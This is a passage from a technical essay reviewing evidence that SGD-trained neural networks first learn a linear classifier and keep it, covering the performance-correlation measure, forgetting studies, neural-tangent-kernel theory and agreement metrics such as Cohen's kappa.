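The three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues disagreed about how much of this was already known. One wrote that researchers had discussed SGD's bias towards simple classifiers extensively, but without a crisp formal statement, and called the new measure "highly novel". Another thought the main claim was not new, because earlier papers had argued that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. The reviewer took this to imply that a network is at first similar to a linear model.

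Frequency here refers to Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. A low-frequency wave changes slowly as the input changes, and a high-frequency wave changes quickly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), one of the papers the reviewer named, a network with six layers of 256 units learned a sum of ten waves from 200 points on a line. It fitted the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest.

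After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer conceded that it had been wrong to claim that the Fourier work strictly explains the new observations. The reviewer still doubted that the observations were new, and cited a further experiment by Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*. They trained networks on 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the Adam optimizer and a squared loss. A full Fourier analysis is not feasible with hundreds or thousands of input dimensions, so they reduced each image to one number, its position along the direction in which the images vary most, and analysed how the network's output changed along that direction. The error shrank first for the low frequencies. *Frequency Principle* (2019) reports the same order with the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, and similar results along other directions.

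These experiments are consistent with the claim that networks learn the linear part first, but they don't prove it, because a slowly varying function need not be linear. Suppose the input is a number spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" in the middle half and "no" at both ends. One slow wave describes this rule well, but a linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it can be right on at most 75% of inputs. If a network learned the rule perfectly, the best linear reference would explain 31% of the network's information about the label. A network that learned low frequencies first could therefore diverge from the linear reference almost immediately.

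Xu and colleagues followed the network's numerical output along one direction, whereas the performance correlation uses only the predicted classes and the labels, over all the test images. Nakkiran and colleagues list this among the advantages of the performance correlation. Their measure doesn't depend on what the network does away from the data, and it can be estimated in high dimensions.

None of the four tasks was designed to separate a preference for linear functions from a preference for low frequencies. In the sinusoid task with a long $w'$, the linear term is also the slowly varying one, so either preference would produce the same curves. A task like the one with "yes" in the middle would distinguish them, since its slow part is not linear.

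*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also keeps the ideas apart, noting that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent and listing the frequency results as one of them. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn the patterns that occur most often in the training data, rather than favouring slow or statistically simple functions as such. In natural data, the most frequent patterns may happen to be both slow and statistically simple.

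The same reviewer had argued that Alain and Bengio's work on probes already showed that networks learn functions of increasing complexity, but accepted the response on this point. Alain and Bengio's probes compare a network's layers with one another, and steady improvement from layer to layer doesn't show what the network learns first during training.

According to the summary of the reviews for the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, much "folklore knowledge" already existed about SGD leading to approximately linear models, and the paper formalized it. That seems fair. The general expectation was older, and the 2019 experiments added a way to measure the effect and values for four tasks.

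The experiments did not explain why the network fits the linear part first. In their reply to reviewers, which NeurIPS published, the researchers say that their theory addresses only why the network later keeps what it has learned.

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) study a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on a squared loss, with inputs from a broad class of well-behaved distributions. They prove that if only the first layer learns, the network's outputs early in training stay close to those of a linear model trained alongside it from zero. This holds for the training examples and, on average, for new inputs from the same distribution. When the inputs vary to a similar degree in every direction, the match lasts until the linear model is nearly as good as it can get, which corresponds to the end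 of the first phase. If the second layer learns too, the matching model also uses the length of the input vector, so it is no longer strictly linear.

The only thing the proof assumes about the labels is that they are bounded, so it also covers tasks on which every linear model does badly. On those tasks, the network would begin by imitating a poor classifier. Hu and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the 2019 finding and treat the frequency results as a separate line of work. But the theorem guarantees only that the network's numerical outputs are close to the linear model's, so it doesn't predict how much of the network's performance the linear model explains. The evidence for that share is still the measured values of 0.74 to 0.80.

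## Is the linear part kept later in training?

The second claim of Nakkiran and colleagues concerns everything after $T_0$. In natural settings, they say, for all $t > T_0$,

$$\mu_Y(F_t;L) \approx I(L;Y),$$

and $\mu$ does not shrink significantly even if SGD continues until the network fits every training example. Because $\mu = I(L;Y) - I(L;Y|F_t)$, this is the same as saying that $I(L;Y|F_t)$ stays near zero. Someone who already has the network's answer would learn almost nothing more about the label from the linear reference.

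The plateau in the curves for all four tasks fits this. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that $\mu$ would shrink if the network forgot the linear classifier, and it doesn't. They summarize the pattern by phase:

| Quantity | First phase | Middle phase | Overfitting phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | rises | rises | rises |
| Test accuracy and the network's information about the label | rise | rise | level |
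| Performance correlation $\mu$ | close to the network's information | level, near the reference's information | level |
| Unexplained part, $I(F_t;Y\mid L)$ | near 0 | rises | level |
| What the reference would add to the network, $I(L;Y\mid F_t)$ | falls | near 0 | near 0 |

The last two rows are $I(F_t;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$ with $\mu$ subtracted, so they aren't separate evidence. The "near 0" in the last row understates the gap at the start of the middle phase. At $T_0$ the network lacks 20% to 26% of the reference's information, so $\mu$ has to rise by about that much to reach $I(L;Y)$. The network therefore learns some more of the linear part during the level stretch.

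### How much of the plateau is automatic

A perfectly accurate network has $\mu = I(L;Y)$ whatever the reference classifier, and a highly accurate network has a $\mu$ close to that. For example, if the network is 99% accurate and the reference is a null classifier that makes random errors and is 87% accurate, they agree on 86.3% of images. This gives a $\mu$ of 0.423 bits, which is 95% of the null classifier's $I(L;Y)$ of 0.443 bits. With accuracies of 90% and 75%, $\mu$ is 0.119 bits, or 63% of an $I(L;Y)$ of 0.189 bits.

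There is a simple approximation. For balanced labels and even errors, $\mu$ with an unrelated reference is about

$$(2a-1)^2 \, I(L;Y),$$

where $a$ is the network's accuracy. The reference's accuracy hardly matters, although the true value is slightly lower when the reference is strong. The formula gives 96% and 64% for the two examples.

We can use this to work out what the curves would look like if, after $T_0$, the network kept only the overlap with the linear classifier that follows from accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues don't list the networks' final accuracies, so for the table below we assume values that fit the scales of their graphs.

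| Task | Assumed late accuracy | $I(L;Y)$ | $\mu$ at $T_0$ | Late $\mu$ if errors are unrelated | Same, as a share of $I(L;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 99% | 0.278 | 0.206 | 0.266 | 96% |
| MNIST | 97% | 0.443 | 0.350 | 0.385 | 87% |
| Animals against objects | 90% | 0.189 | 0.151 | 0.119 | 63% |
| First five against last five | 68% | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 13% |

On the sinusoid and MNIST tasks, $\mu$ would rise after $T_0$ even if the network lost all resemblance to the linear classifier, so the plateau is almost no evidence that the network keeps the linear part. On the animals-versus-objects task, $\mu$ would fall by 0.03 bits in the same case, which is less than a twentieth of the height of the published graph and easy to miss.

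Only the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five gives a clear test. There $\mu$ would lose more than four fifths of its value, and the published curve doesn't. This reference also suits the question because Nakkiran and colleagues fitted it to the network at $T_0$, so it represents what the network had learned by then. The task's advantage depends on the network, though, since the 18-layer network that exceeds 90% on it would get at least 64% of $I(L;Y)$ automatically.

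These figures probably understate the automatic part, because real classifiers share more errors with each other than with a null classifier.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the network's retention of the linear part to explain some of its generalization. But when the plateau follows from high test accuracy, it can't also explain that accuracy. Their argument needs evidence that the network keeps more of the linear part than its accuracy alone would guarantee.

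### Two sharper checks

The simplest improvement is to plot both the measured and null values of $\mu$ at every checkpoint. The gap between the two curves then shows retention. This gap can only be small when the network is very accurate. At 99% accuracy on MNIST, for example, the null value is only 0.020 bits below $I(L;Y)$. Tasks on which test accuracy stays well below 100% suit this comparison better.

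Another check uses counts instead of bits. It measures the network's accuracy on the test images that the linear reference classifies correctly. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, this equals the network's overall accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues refer to this quantity in the informal version of their claim, where they write that the network will "perform well on the fraction of the population classified by the simple classifier".

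If we again assume balanced labels and even errors, we can convert the published figures at $T_0$ into this share. The table also gives the share late in training for two cases, one with unrelated errors and one with $\mu = I(L;Y)$.

| Task | At $T_0$ | Late, errors unrelated | Late, $\mu = I(L;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 89% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 93% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Animals against objects | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
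| First five against last five | 83% | 68% | 85% |

A raw retention figure is uninformative without the network's overall accuracy, which is the retention expected by chance. On animals against objects, for example, being right on 90% of the reference's correct photographs is far above chance at $T_0$, when the network's overall accuracy is 75%, but exactly chance once its overall accuracy has reached 90%.

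On the task in the last row, $\mu$ is highest when the network gets about 85% of the reference's correct images right, rather than 100% as one might expect. Suppose the network is 68% accurate and gets every image right that the reference gets right. Then the network is right whenever the two disagree, but only 64% of the time when they agree. The reference's answer therefore helps in judging when to trust the network, which adds 0.059 bits. Since the reference carries only 0.019 bits by itself, $\mu$ is −0.041.

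So either the formal or the informal version of the claim can hold without the other. On this task, $\mu$ can plateau at $I(L;Y)$ while the network misclassifies 15% of the images that the reference gets right, and a network that kept all of those correct answers would have a lower $\mu$. A test of retention should report the share of correct answers kept along with $\mu$.

### Which examples do networks forget?

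Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) looked more directly, at individual examples, in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. They counted "forgetting events", in which the network classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. They checked each example only when it appeared in a training batch, so their counts are lower bounds.

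In five runs with different random seeds, 91.7% of MNIST training images were never forgotten in any run after being learned. The figure was 75.3% on a harder version of MNIST, in which every image's pixels are shuffled in the same way, and 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network finished with a test error of 4%, so a network can forget and relearn many examples and still end up very accurate. Measurements of $\mu$ at widely spaced checkpoints would miss most of this forgetting.

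Two findings by Toneva and colleagues fit the idea that early learning lasts. Examples that the network learned later tended to be forgotten more often, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the network trained alternately on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had never been forgotten and 5,000 that had, its accuracy on the first group fell little while it trained on the second.

The never-forgotten images tend to be easy to recognize, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky. Toneva and colleagues didn't check whether these are also the images a linear classifier gets right. Sorting the images by whether the linear reference is right and comparing the number of forgetting events in each group would test this with little compute.

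Much forgetting is also temporary. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned pretrained networks on retinal scans and bird photographs, and recorded after every epoch whether each training image was classified correctly. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of images were learned and then steadily lost. Forgotten images mostly switched back and forth between correct and incorrect. Fine-tuning starts from features that are already good, so the percentages may differ for networks trained from scratch. Still, a retention check at a single late checkpoint could count an image as lost even if the network classifies it correctly again an epoch later. Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints would guard against that.

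The second claim is about test images, and for those there is evidence of real loss. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, define the forget fraction $F_e$ as the share of test points that the network gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at the end of training. Its counterpart $L_e$ is the share that is wrong at epoch $e$ and right at the end. (These symbols are theirs, and have nothing to do with the network classifier and linear reference above.) The two determine the change in accuracy:

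$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{accuracy at epoch } e + L_e - F_e.$$

Test accuracy can therefore rise throughout training while $F_e$ stays above zero. Stern and colleagues found this with convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Many of the final errors were on images that the network had classified correctly for much of training, so random flickering in its predictions doesn't explain them. Three sizes of one network had about the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the forget fraction grew with size.

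The lost answers were useful. Combining the final network with checkpoints from the middle of training raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 65.3% to 68.3%, whereas combining it with checkpoints from the last epochs gave only 65.6%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was much smaller, from 78.9% to 79.4%. The gain was more than eight points when 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images had wrong labels.

None of this directly contradicts the second claim, because Stern and colleagues didn't ask whether a linear classifier would have got the forgotten images right. The losses could all come from the non-linear part. But setting $e$ to $T_0$ would turn their measure into a retention test. If a network's final errors on animals against objects were unrelated to its earlier ones, going from 75% to 90% accuracy would give a forget fraction of 7.5% of the test set. A value well below that would show retention beyond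 chance, without a linear reference. Computing the forget fraction separately for images that the reference gets right and wrong would show which part the network keeps better.

### Keeping the answers but not the rule

A stronger reading of the claim is that the early, simple rule survives inside the later network. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) report evidence against this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained image networks on real photographs and, during training, tested them on artificial images that matched only simple statistics of each class, such as the average value of each pixel and how pixel values vary together, and were otherwise as random as possible.

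The networks did well on the artificial images early in training but later lost this ability. Belrose and colleagues also took a real image of one class and adjusted the distribution of each pixel's values to match another class. In one example, the adjusted dog is still clearly recognizable as a dog. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign such an image to the class its pixel statistics came from, most strongly at around 512 steps. After that they increasingly relied on finer structure.

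A linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on the class's average image. A network that stops responding to these averages therefore no longer behaves like the linear reference on images where averages and finer structure conflict. On ordinary test images, averages and finer structure usually indicate the same class, so the network can keep the reference's correct answers while reaching them in a different way. The performance correlation measures only the answers on the test distribution, so the second claim, that the linear part is kept, is defensible only in that sense.

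### A case where retention is provable

Nakkiran and colleagues support the claim with a theorem about a simplified setting. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except two. The first number is the label, with its sign flipped with probability $p$. The other non-zero number is a 1 in a random position among the remaining $d-1$, chosen independently of the label.

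The simple rule is to look only at the first number. This rule is right on a fraction $1-p$ of inputs, and no classifier can do better on new data. The training set is very small compared with $\sqrt d$, so almost certainly no two training examples share a random position. With 100 examples and a million positions, the expected number of pairs that share a position is about 0.005. A linear classifier can therefore memorize each example using a weight that no other example uses.

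This means a classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still do very badly on new inputs. For example, a classifier with weight −1 on the first number can use its private weights to correct every training example and reach 100% training accuracy. The private weights almost never affect its prediction on a new input, so it predicts the opposite of what the first number indicates and is right only with probability $p$.

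SGD doesn't end up there because the loss, the average of $(1 - y\langle w,x\rangle)^2$, is zero when every training output equals its label.

1. Each SGD step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input. As a result, training converges to the perfect fit that lies closest to the starting weights.
2. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if the first number of example $j$ matches its label and $-1$ if it doesn't. Write $w_1$ for the weight on the first number. To fit example $j$ exactly, its private weight multiplied by its label must equal $1 - s_j w_1$.
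3. Suppose the private weights start at zero and $w_1$ starts at $c$. The squared distance from the start is then $(w_1-c)^2 + \sum_j (1-s_jw_1)^2$.
4. This is smallest at $w_1 = (c + \sum_j s_j)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If a share $p$ of them have the wrong sign, the sum is $n(1-2p)$, and $w_1$ approaches $1-2p$ as $n$ grows.

Each example can be fit with its private weight, but it also pulls on $w_1$. Clean examples pull $w_1$ towards 1 and noisy ones pull it towards −1, so the average pull is $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$.

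With $p = 0.1$, 100 training examples and a start at the simple rule ($c = 1$), training moves $w_1$ from 1 to $81/101 = 0.80$. The private weights grow to 0.20 in size for the 90 clean examples and 1.80 for the 10 noisy ones, so the classifier fits the noise and training accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. A new input has a 0.01% chance of landing on a private weight. Otherwise its output is 0.80 times its first number, so the classifier is still right 90% of the time.

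With the simple rule as the reference, $\mu$ is 0.531 bits before training and almost exactly the same afterwards. An unrelated reference of the same accuracy would give 0.320 bits, so $\mu$ does not stay the same automatically.

The theorem covers a range of starting weights, including zero. The weight on the first number must not be too negative, and every other weight must be smaller in absolute value than $1-2p$ by some margin. The limit on the other weights matters because training never changes most of them. If they all started at 1, the output for a new input would be $\pm0.80 + 1$, which is always positive, so test accuracy would be 50%.

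The theorem is about a linear model that starts reasonably close to a simple solution, not about a neural network. It also covers only the overfitting phase, since everything beyond the simple rule is noise, with no non-linear pattern to learn. It therefore does not address the harder part of the second claim, that a network keeps its linear part while it learns useful non-linear ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues called the theorem "only a toy example" with little relevance to the rest of the paper.

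## When the linear phase appears and when it does not

The retention theorem holds only for certain starting weights, and the experimental evidence is also limited. Nakkiran and colleagues say their results were consistent across architectures and training settings, but their published curves and shares for the linear reference come from two networks trained in the same way.

| Condition | Published results with the linear reference | Claims without published results |
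|---|---|---|
| Architecture | one convolutional network for the image tasks, one fully connected network for the sinusoid | other architectures behave consistently |
| Learning rate and batch size | one setting per network | other settings behave consistently |
| Optimizer and regularization | plain SGD, no dropout or weight decay | preliminary experiments suggest that these choices don't matter |
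| Number of classes | two | preliminary results suggest the same for more |
| Starting weights | ten random draws from one standard scheme | none |

They also trained an 18-layer network with momentum, which adds a running average of past steps to each new step. But they compared that network with small convolutional networks, not with a linear classifier.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues asked for curves of $\mu$ in settings where the linear phase might fail, to learn "what exactly is necessary" for the effect. The reviewer suggested a bad initialization, a different optimizer, and an unusual parameterization of the network. SGD with a small negative weight decay could imitate a different optimizer, because it makes the weights grow and so cancels any bias SGD has toward small weights. The May 2019 preprint has no such curves, and the reviewer left the score unchanged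 after reading the reply.

### Starts that plain SGD does not recover from

The preprint includes one bad start, although Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure $\mu$ for it. The data are points on a plane labelled by a linear rule, with 10% of the labels wrong. Two copies of a small network started with 88% training accuracy. The good start came from running SGD for 100 steps from random weights. For the bad start, Nakkiran and colleagues added randomly labelled points to the training set and fitted the network to everything. When they then trained this network on only the original points, it fitted all of them, but its accuracy on new points did not improve.

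Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, built similar starting points for standard image networks. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained the network to fit these labels. They then trained it on the original images with the correct labels. Across four networks and four datasets, plain SGD still reached about 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower than from a random start.

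They also tested three common additions to plain SGD: data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and mirrored images), weight decay and momentum. The table gives test accuracies for an 18-layer network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
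| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD barely moved the weights from the bad start: they travelled 0.21 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD changing a bad model just enough to fit the training labels.

This complicates the idea that SGD retains what it learns early, because SGD keeps a simple solution when it begins from a random start but a complicated one when it begins from the bad start. Nakkiran and colleagues make their claims about plain SGD, without additions that favour simple solutions. Liu and colleagues also found the strongest dependence on the start in that setting.

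Liu and colleagues did not compute $\mu$, so their result does not show that the linear phase disappears. A network that has memorised random labels has almost no information about the correct ones, so its accuracy still has to rise to 56%. A linear classifier might explain the early part of that rise.

The optimizer can also matter after the network has fitted the training set. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) trains a network from the same kind of start, with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because the gradient and its variation between batches both vanish at a perfect fit. Adding random noise to the labels during training keeps the weights moving, and the network came within 1% of the test accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

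### Why a linear phase should occur

The proof by Hu and colleagues that a network at first imitates a linear model starts from how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another:

1. While the weights are close to their starting values, a step on example $x'$ changes the output on $x$ by an amount proportional to the error on $x'$ times a number $K(x,x')$. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that affect one output also affect the other.
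2. In a wide, fully connected network with random weights, $K$ depends almost entirely on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$ and on their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries).
3. If the inputs have many roughly independent entries, their lengths are almost equal and any two of them are almost perpendicular. With 3,072 independent entries of variance 1, the inner product divided by 3,072 is typically about 0.02 in size.
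4. Over such a narrow range, a straight line approximates $K$ well. A kernel that is a straight-line function of the inner product is the kernel of a linear model, so the network's outputs change as a linear model's would.

The approximation error for each pair of examples is small, but there are very many pairs, so much of the proof consists of showing that the errors do not accumulate.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

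- The inputs have mean zero, and no direction varies much more than the average. Apart from a linear transformation, their entries are independent and rarely extreme.
- The number of training examples $n$ and the width of the network $m$ are both at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and ¼.
- Hidden units come in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the network's output starts at exactly zero.
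- Training uses gradient descent on the whole training set with a squared loss.

The width condition is mild when only the first layer learns. When only the second layer learns, the required width depends on the non-linear function between the layers. For functions that replace negative values with zero, as in the networks of Nakkiran and colleagues, the width must be at least of order $d^{2+\alpha}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ inputs, $d^2$ alone is more than 9 million.

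The agreement lasts for a number of steps proportional to $d\log d/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In that time, a linear model gets close to its final weights in every direction where the inputs have a variance around 1. It takes longer in directions with very little variance, so Hu and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal linear model only if the inputs vary enough in every direction.

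Photographs break several of these assumptions, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and raw pixel values don't average to zero. The theorem's linear model keeps changing during training, but the reference $L$ in the performance correlation is fixed. A network could therefore follow the theorem's model exactly and still have an explained share below 1, because a partly trained linear model and a finished one may make different mistakes.

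### Experiments beyond the theorem

Hu and colleagues first tested a case close to the theory, with 50 random inputs and labels from a small non-linear network. The losses of the trained network and the linear model were indistinguishable for 1,000 steps. After that, the linear model had finished learning and the network kept improving. The gap between their outputs shrank as the number of inputs grew, as the theorem predicts.

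Their main test on photographs was to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers, on 10,000 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 192 inputs. They split each network's test errors into a part that a linear function of the inputs could remove and a remainder. For about 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model, and the networks started to reduce the remainder only after that.

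This extends the evidence to deeper networks and real photographs. It also complements the 2019 experiments by comparing numerical outputs instead of relying on information estimates that are noisy near chance. But the networks used a smooth non-linear function, which makes the matching model exactly linear in the inputs, and the images were much smaller than the originals. Hu and colleagues report results on full-size CIFAR-10 and MNIST images in an appendix.

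For convolutional networks, their theory covers only a one-layer case with one-dimensional inputs and unlimited width, and it requires each filter to cover more than about $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ input values. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 covers 27 of 3,072 values, fewer than $\sqrt{3072}$, which is about 55. The theory therefore does not cover the linear phase that Nakkiran and colleagues observed with such filters.

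### Tasks where the explained share cannot tell us anything

Some labels have no linear signal. The usual example is parity, where the input is a string of 0s and 1s and the label is whether the number of 1s is even. If all strings are equally likely, no single bit helps predict the label, so a linear classifier that minimizes the logistic loss has zero weights and does no better than chance.

With $I(L;Y)=0$, the definition of the performance correlation gives

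$$\mu_Y(F;L) = -I(L;Y|F) \le 0.$$

When there is no linear part to learn, the explained share can't be positive, however the network learns. The network also matches the reference before training begins, so $T_0$ is zero and there is no first phase to measure. A share of zero therefore doesn't mean that the network skipped the linear part.

As with the "exclusive or" points, some linear classifiers still do better than chance here, although training with the logistic loss doesn't find them. Take strings of 20 bits and a classifier that answers "even" whenever at least 10 bits are 1. It is linear, and its accuracy is

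$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{20}}\binom{19}{9} = 58.8\%.$$

That is about as good as the best linear classifier at separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. A study of such a task should therefore say whether its "best" linear classifier has the lowest loss or the highest accuracy.

The measure also fails when a linear classifier is perfect. If $L$ always gives the right label, the network can't add any information about the label, so $I(F;Y|L)$ is zero and the explained share is 1 for any network better than chance. The null classifier also has a share of 1.

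Networks learn some linear rules more easily than others. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained convolutional networks on tasks that a linear classifier can solve perfectly, with the classes in each task differing along a different direction of the input space. The networks did much better for some directions than for others, in an order that the kernel of the untrained network predicted. The explained share would be 1 on all these tasks, including those that the networks learned badly. A better quantity to report is $I(L;Y|F)$, which measures how much of the linear signal the network has missed.

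On tasks between these extremes, the result suggests that the share at $T_0$ may depend on the direction of the linear signal as well as its strength. A convolutional network might learn the linear part early on one task and late on another, even if the best linear accuracy is 75% on both. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the linear phase as a preference for linear functions in general, and comparing two such tasks would be a useful test of their claim.

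Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-10 images using non-linear functions that the untrained network's kernel favours. On these tasks, the networks did worse than their linearized versions, which are linear in the weights around their starting values, not in the pixels. This result is therefore not evidence about the performance correlation, but it does show that changing only the labels can reverse which of two models does better.

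### Large starting weights

The theorem by Hu and colleagues assumes that the network's output starts at zero. With ordinary random weights, the output starts as an arbitrary non-linear function of the input, and larger weights make this function larger. Early in training, the output combines this function with whatever the network learns first.

The explained share partly hides this. If the network has learned the same rule as a 75% accurate linear reference, but the starting function still flips 10% of its answers at random, its accuracy is 70%. The explained share is still 1, because the flips carry no information about the label.

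The share at $T_0$ depends on how the network gains the other five points it needs to match the reference. If it removes the flips, the share stays at 1. If the flips remain and it instead corrects some of the reference's mistakes, the share falls to 0.80, the value Nakkiran and colleagues measured on animals against objects. A leftover from the random start could therefore also explain why the measured shares are below 1, as could a poorly trained reference or early non-linear learning.

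One could test this by repeating the experiment with starting weights of several sizes. Hu and colleagues also mention subtracting the network's starting output from all its later outputs. If the subtraction raised the share at $T_0$, the random start would account for some of the gap.

### Networks that start from pre-trained weights

The explanation for the linear phase relies on random starting weights, because a trained network has a different kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs to predict one non-linear function of CIFAR-10 images. They compared how well its kernel matched 1,000 such functions before and after training. The match improved far more for the function the network had learned than for any of the others.

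A network that has learned useful features should therefore begin a related task by using them, and these features are usually not linear in the pixels. The kernel results suggest that the network's explained share at $T_0$ would be lower than that of a randomly initialized network. If its errors were unrelated to those of the linear reference, the share on animals against objects would fall from 0.80 to the null share, which Nakkiran and colleagues report as 0.31. The actual share would probably be higher than 0.31, since real classifiers tend to share errors.

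Such a network may also overtake the linear reference within a few steps, so checkpoints saved once per epoch would miss the whole first phase. The number of steps to $T_0$ is worth reporting with the share, because a low share after ten steps reflects a different kind of learning from the same share after ten epochs.

### Before the linear phase, a constant answer

Another stage of training may come before the linear phase. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks often start by giving almost the same output for every input. This output is close to the average label, the best answer for a model that ignores its input. They observed this in convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs. People who learned to match pictures of planets and plants over three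 days showed a similar bias early on.

This stage appears because every training example pushes the constant part of the output, so the pushes add up. Rubruck and colleagues prove that linear networks with bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums) learn this part first if the data are sufficiently symmetric. Linear networks without bias terms did not show the stage in their main task. Convolutional networks without bias terms did, because ordinary images have a lot in common, and what they share acts like a constant input. The stage disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class in a separate region of a larger image, so that different classes no longer overlapped.

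While the network predicts the same class for every image, $I(F;Y)$ and $\mu$ are both zero, so the explained share is undefined. When classes are imbalanced, this stage can still look like progress on an accuracy curve. In one experiment, Rubruck and colleagues used two digits, one twice as common as the other, so always predicting the more common digit gives 67% accuracy. This is a good reason to define $T_0$ by information, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, rather than by accuracy.

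The constant part can also lower the explained share after the network has started to tell images apart. Suppose the network and a 75% accurate linear reference compute the same score, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width. The reference labels an image "object" when its score is above zero. The network's output still includes a constant that shifts it towards "animal", so the network labels an image "object" only when its score is very high, say for 12% of objects and 0.6% of animals.

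This network is 56% accurate, and its answers carry 0.048 bits of information about the label. The reference explains only 69% of that information, even though the network has learned nothing non-linear. The rest comes from the network's rare "object" answers, which pick out the photographs on which the reference is most likely to be right. The reference's yes/no answer does not include this confidence.

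On a balanced task, an unwanted constant can come from the random starting weights, and learning the best constant answer removes it. On an unbalanced task, the best constant answer favours the common class. In both cases, the share can be recomputed after moving the threshold so that the network gives each answer as often as the reference does. In the example, this raises the share to 1. The original share still describes the network's actual predictions, so both shares are worth reporting.

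### Newer architectures

One search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that compute the performance correlation on a newer architecture, such as the transformers used in current language models, but it may have missed some.

The closest match was *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), which studies how transformers learn arithmetic. It also uses mutual information, but measures it between the digits of the input numbers and the digits of the answer rather than between two classifiers and a label. For sums of four uniformly drawn numbers, the paper proves that only the leading digit of the answer shares information with any single input digit. The lower digits do so only once the carry into the next place is known.

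A linear classifier with a separate weight for each possible digit in each position has nothing to learn from the logistic loss for the lower digits of the answer, as in the parity task. Applying the performance correlation here could give an informative explained share for the leading digit, but for the lower digits the share would be zero or negative, regardless of the order in which the transformer learned them.

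## Agreement between predictions as an alternative

A simpler way to compare a network with a linear classifier is to count the images on which they make the same prediction. Several studies of training have measured agreement this way, some between a network and a simpler model and others among many networks.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers predict the same class. In a two-class task this happens when both are right or both are wrong. Write $A_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ for the agreement that unrelated errors produce at accuracies $a$ and $b$. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $A$ with this value:

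$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

This version of kappa compares only whether each classifier is right or wrong on an image, so in a task with many classes, two different wrong answers to the same image count as agreement. It is 0 when the classifiers' errors are unrelated, 1 when they agree perfectly, and negative when they err together less often than expected by chance. Robert Geirhos and co-authors call it error consistency and used it to compare networks with human observers.

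The table scores the four imaginary networks from the worked examples against the same 75% accurate linear reference.

| Network | Both right | Only one right | Neither right | Raw agreement | Kappa | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Unrelated errors | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0.625 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Non-overlapping errors | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
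| Noisy copy | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1 |

Kappa is zero for the network with unrelated errors, whereas the explained share is 0.24, so kappa needs no separate null classifier. For the noisy copy, kappa is only 0.53 because the copy disagrees with the reference on a fifth of the photographs. Those random disagreements don't lower the explained share.

The scores differ because they answer different questions:

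| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often would replacing the network with the linear reference leave the answer unchanged? |
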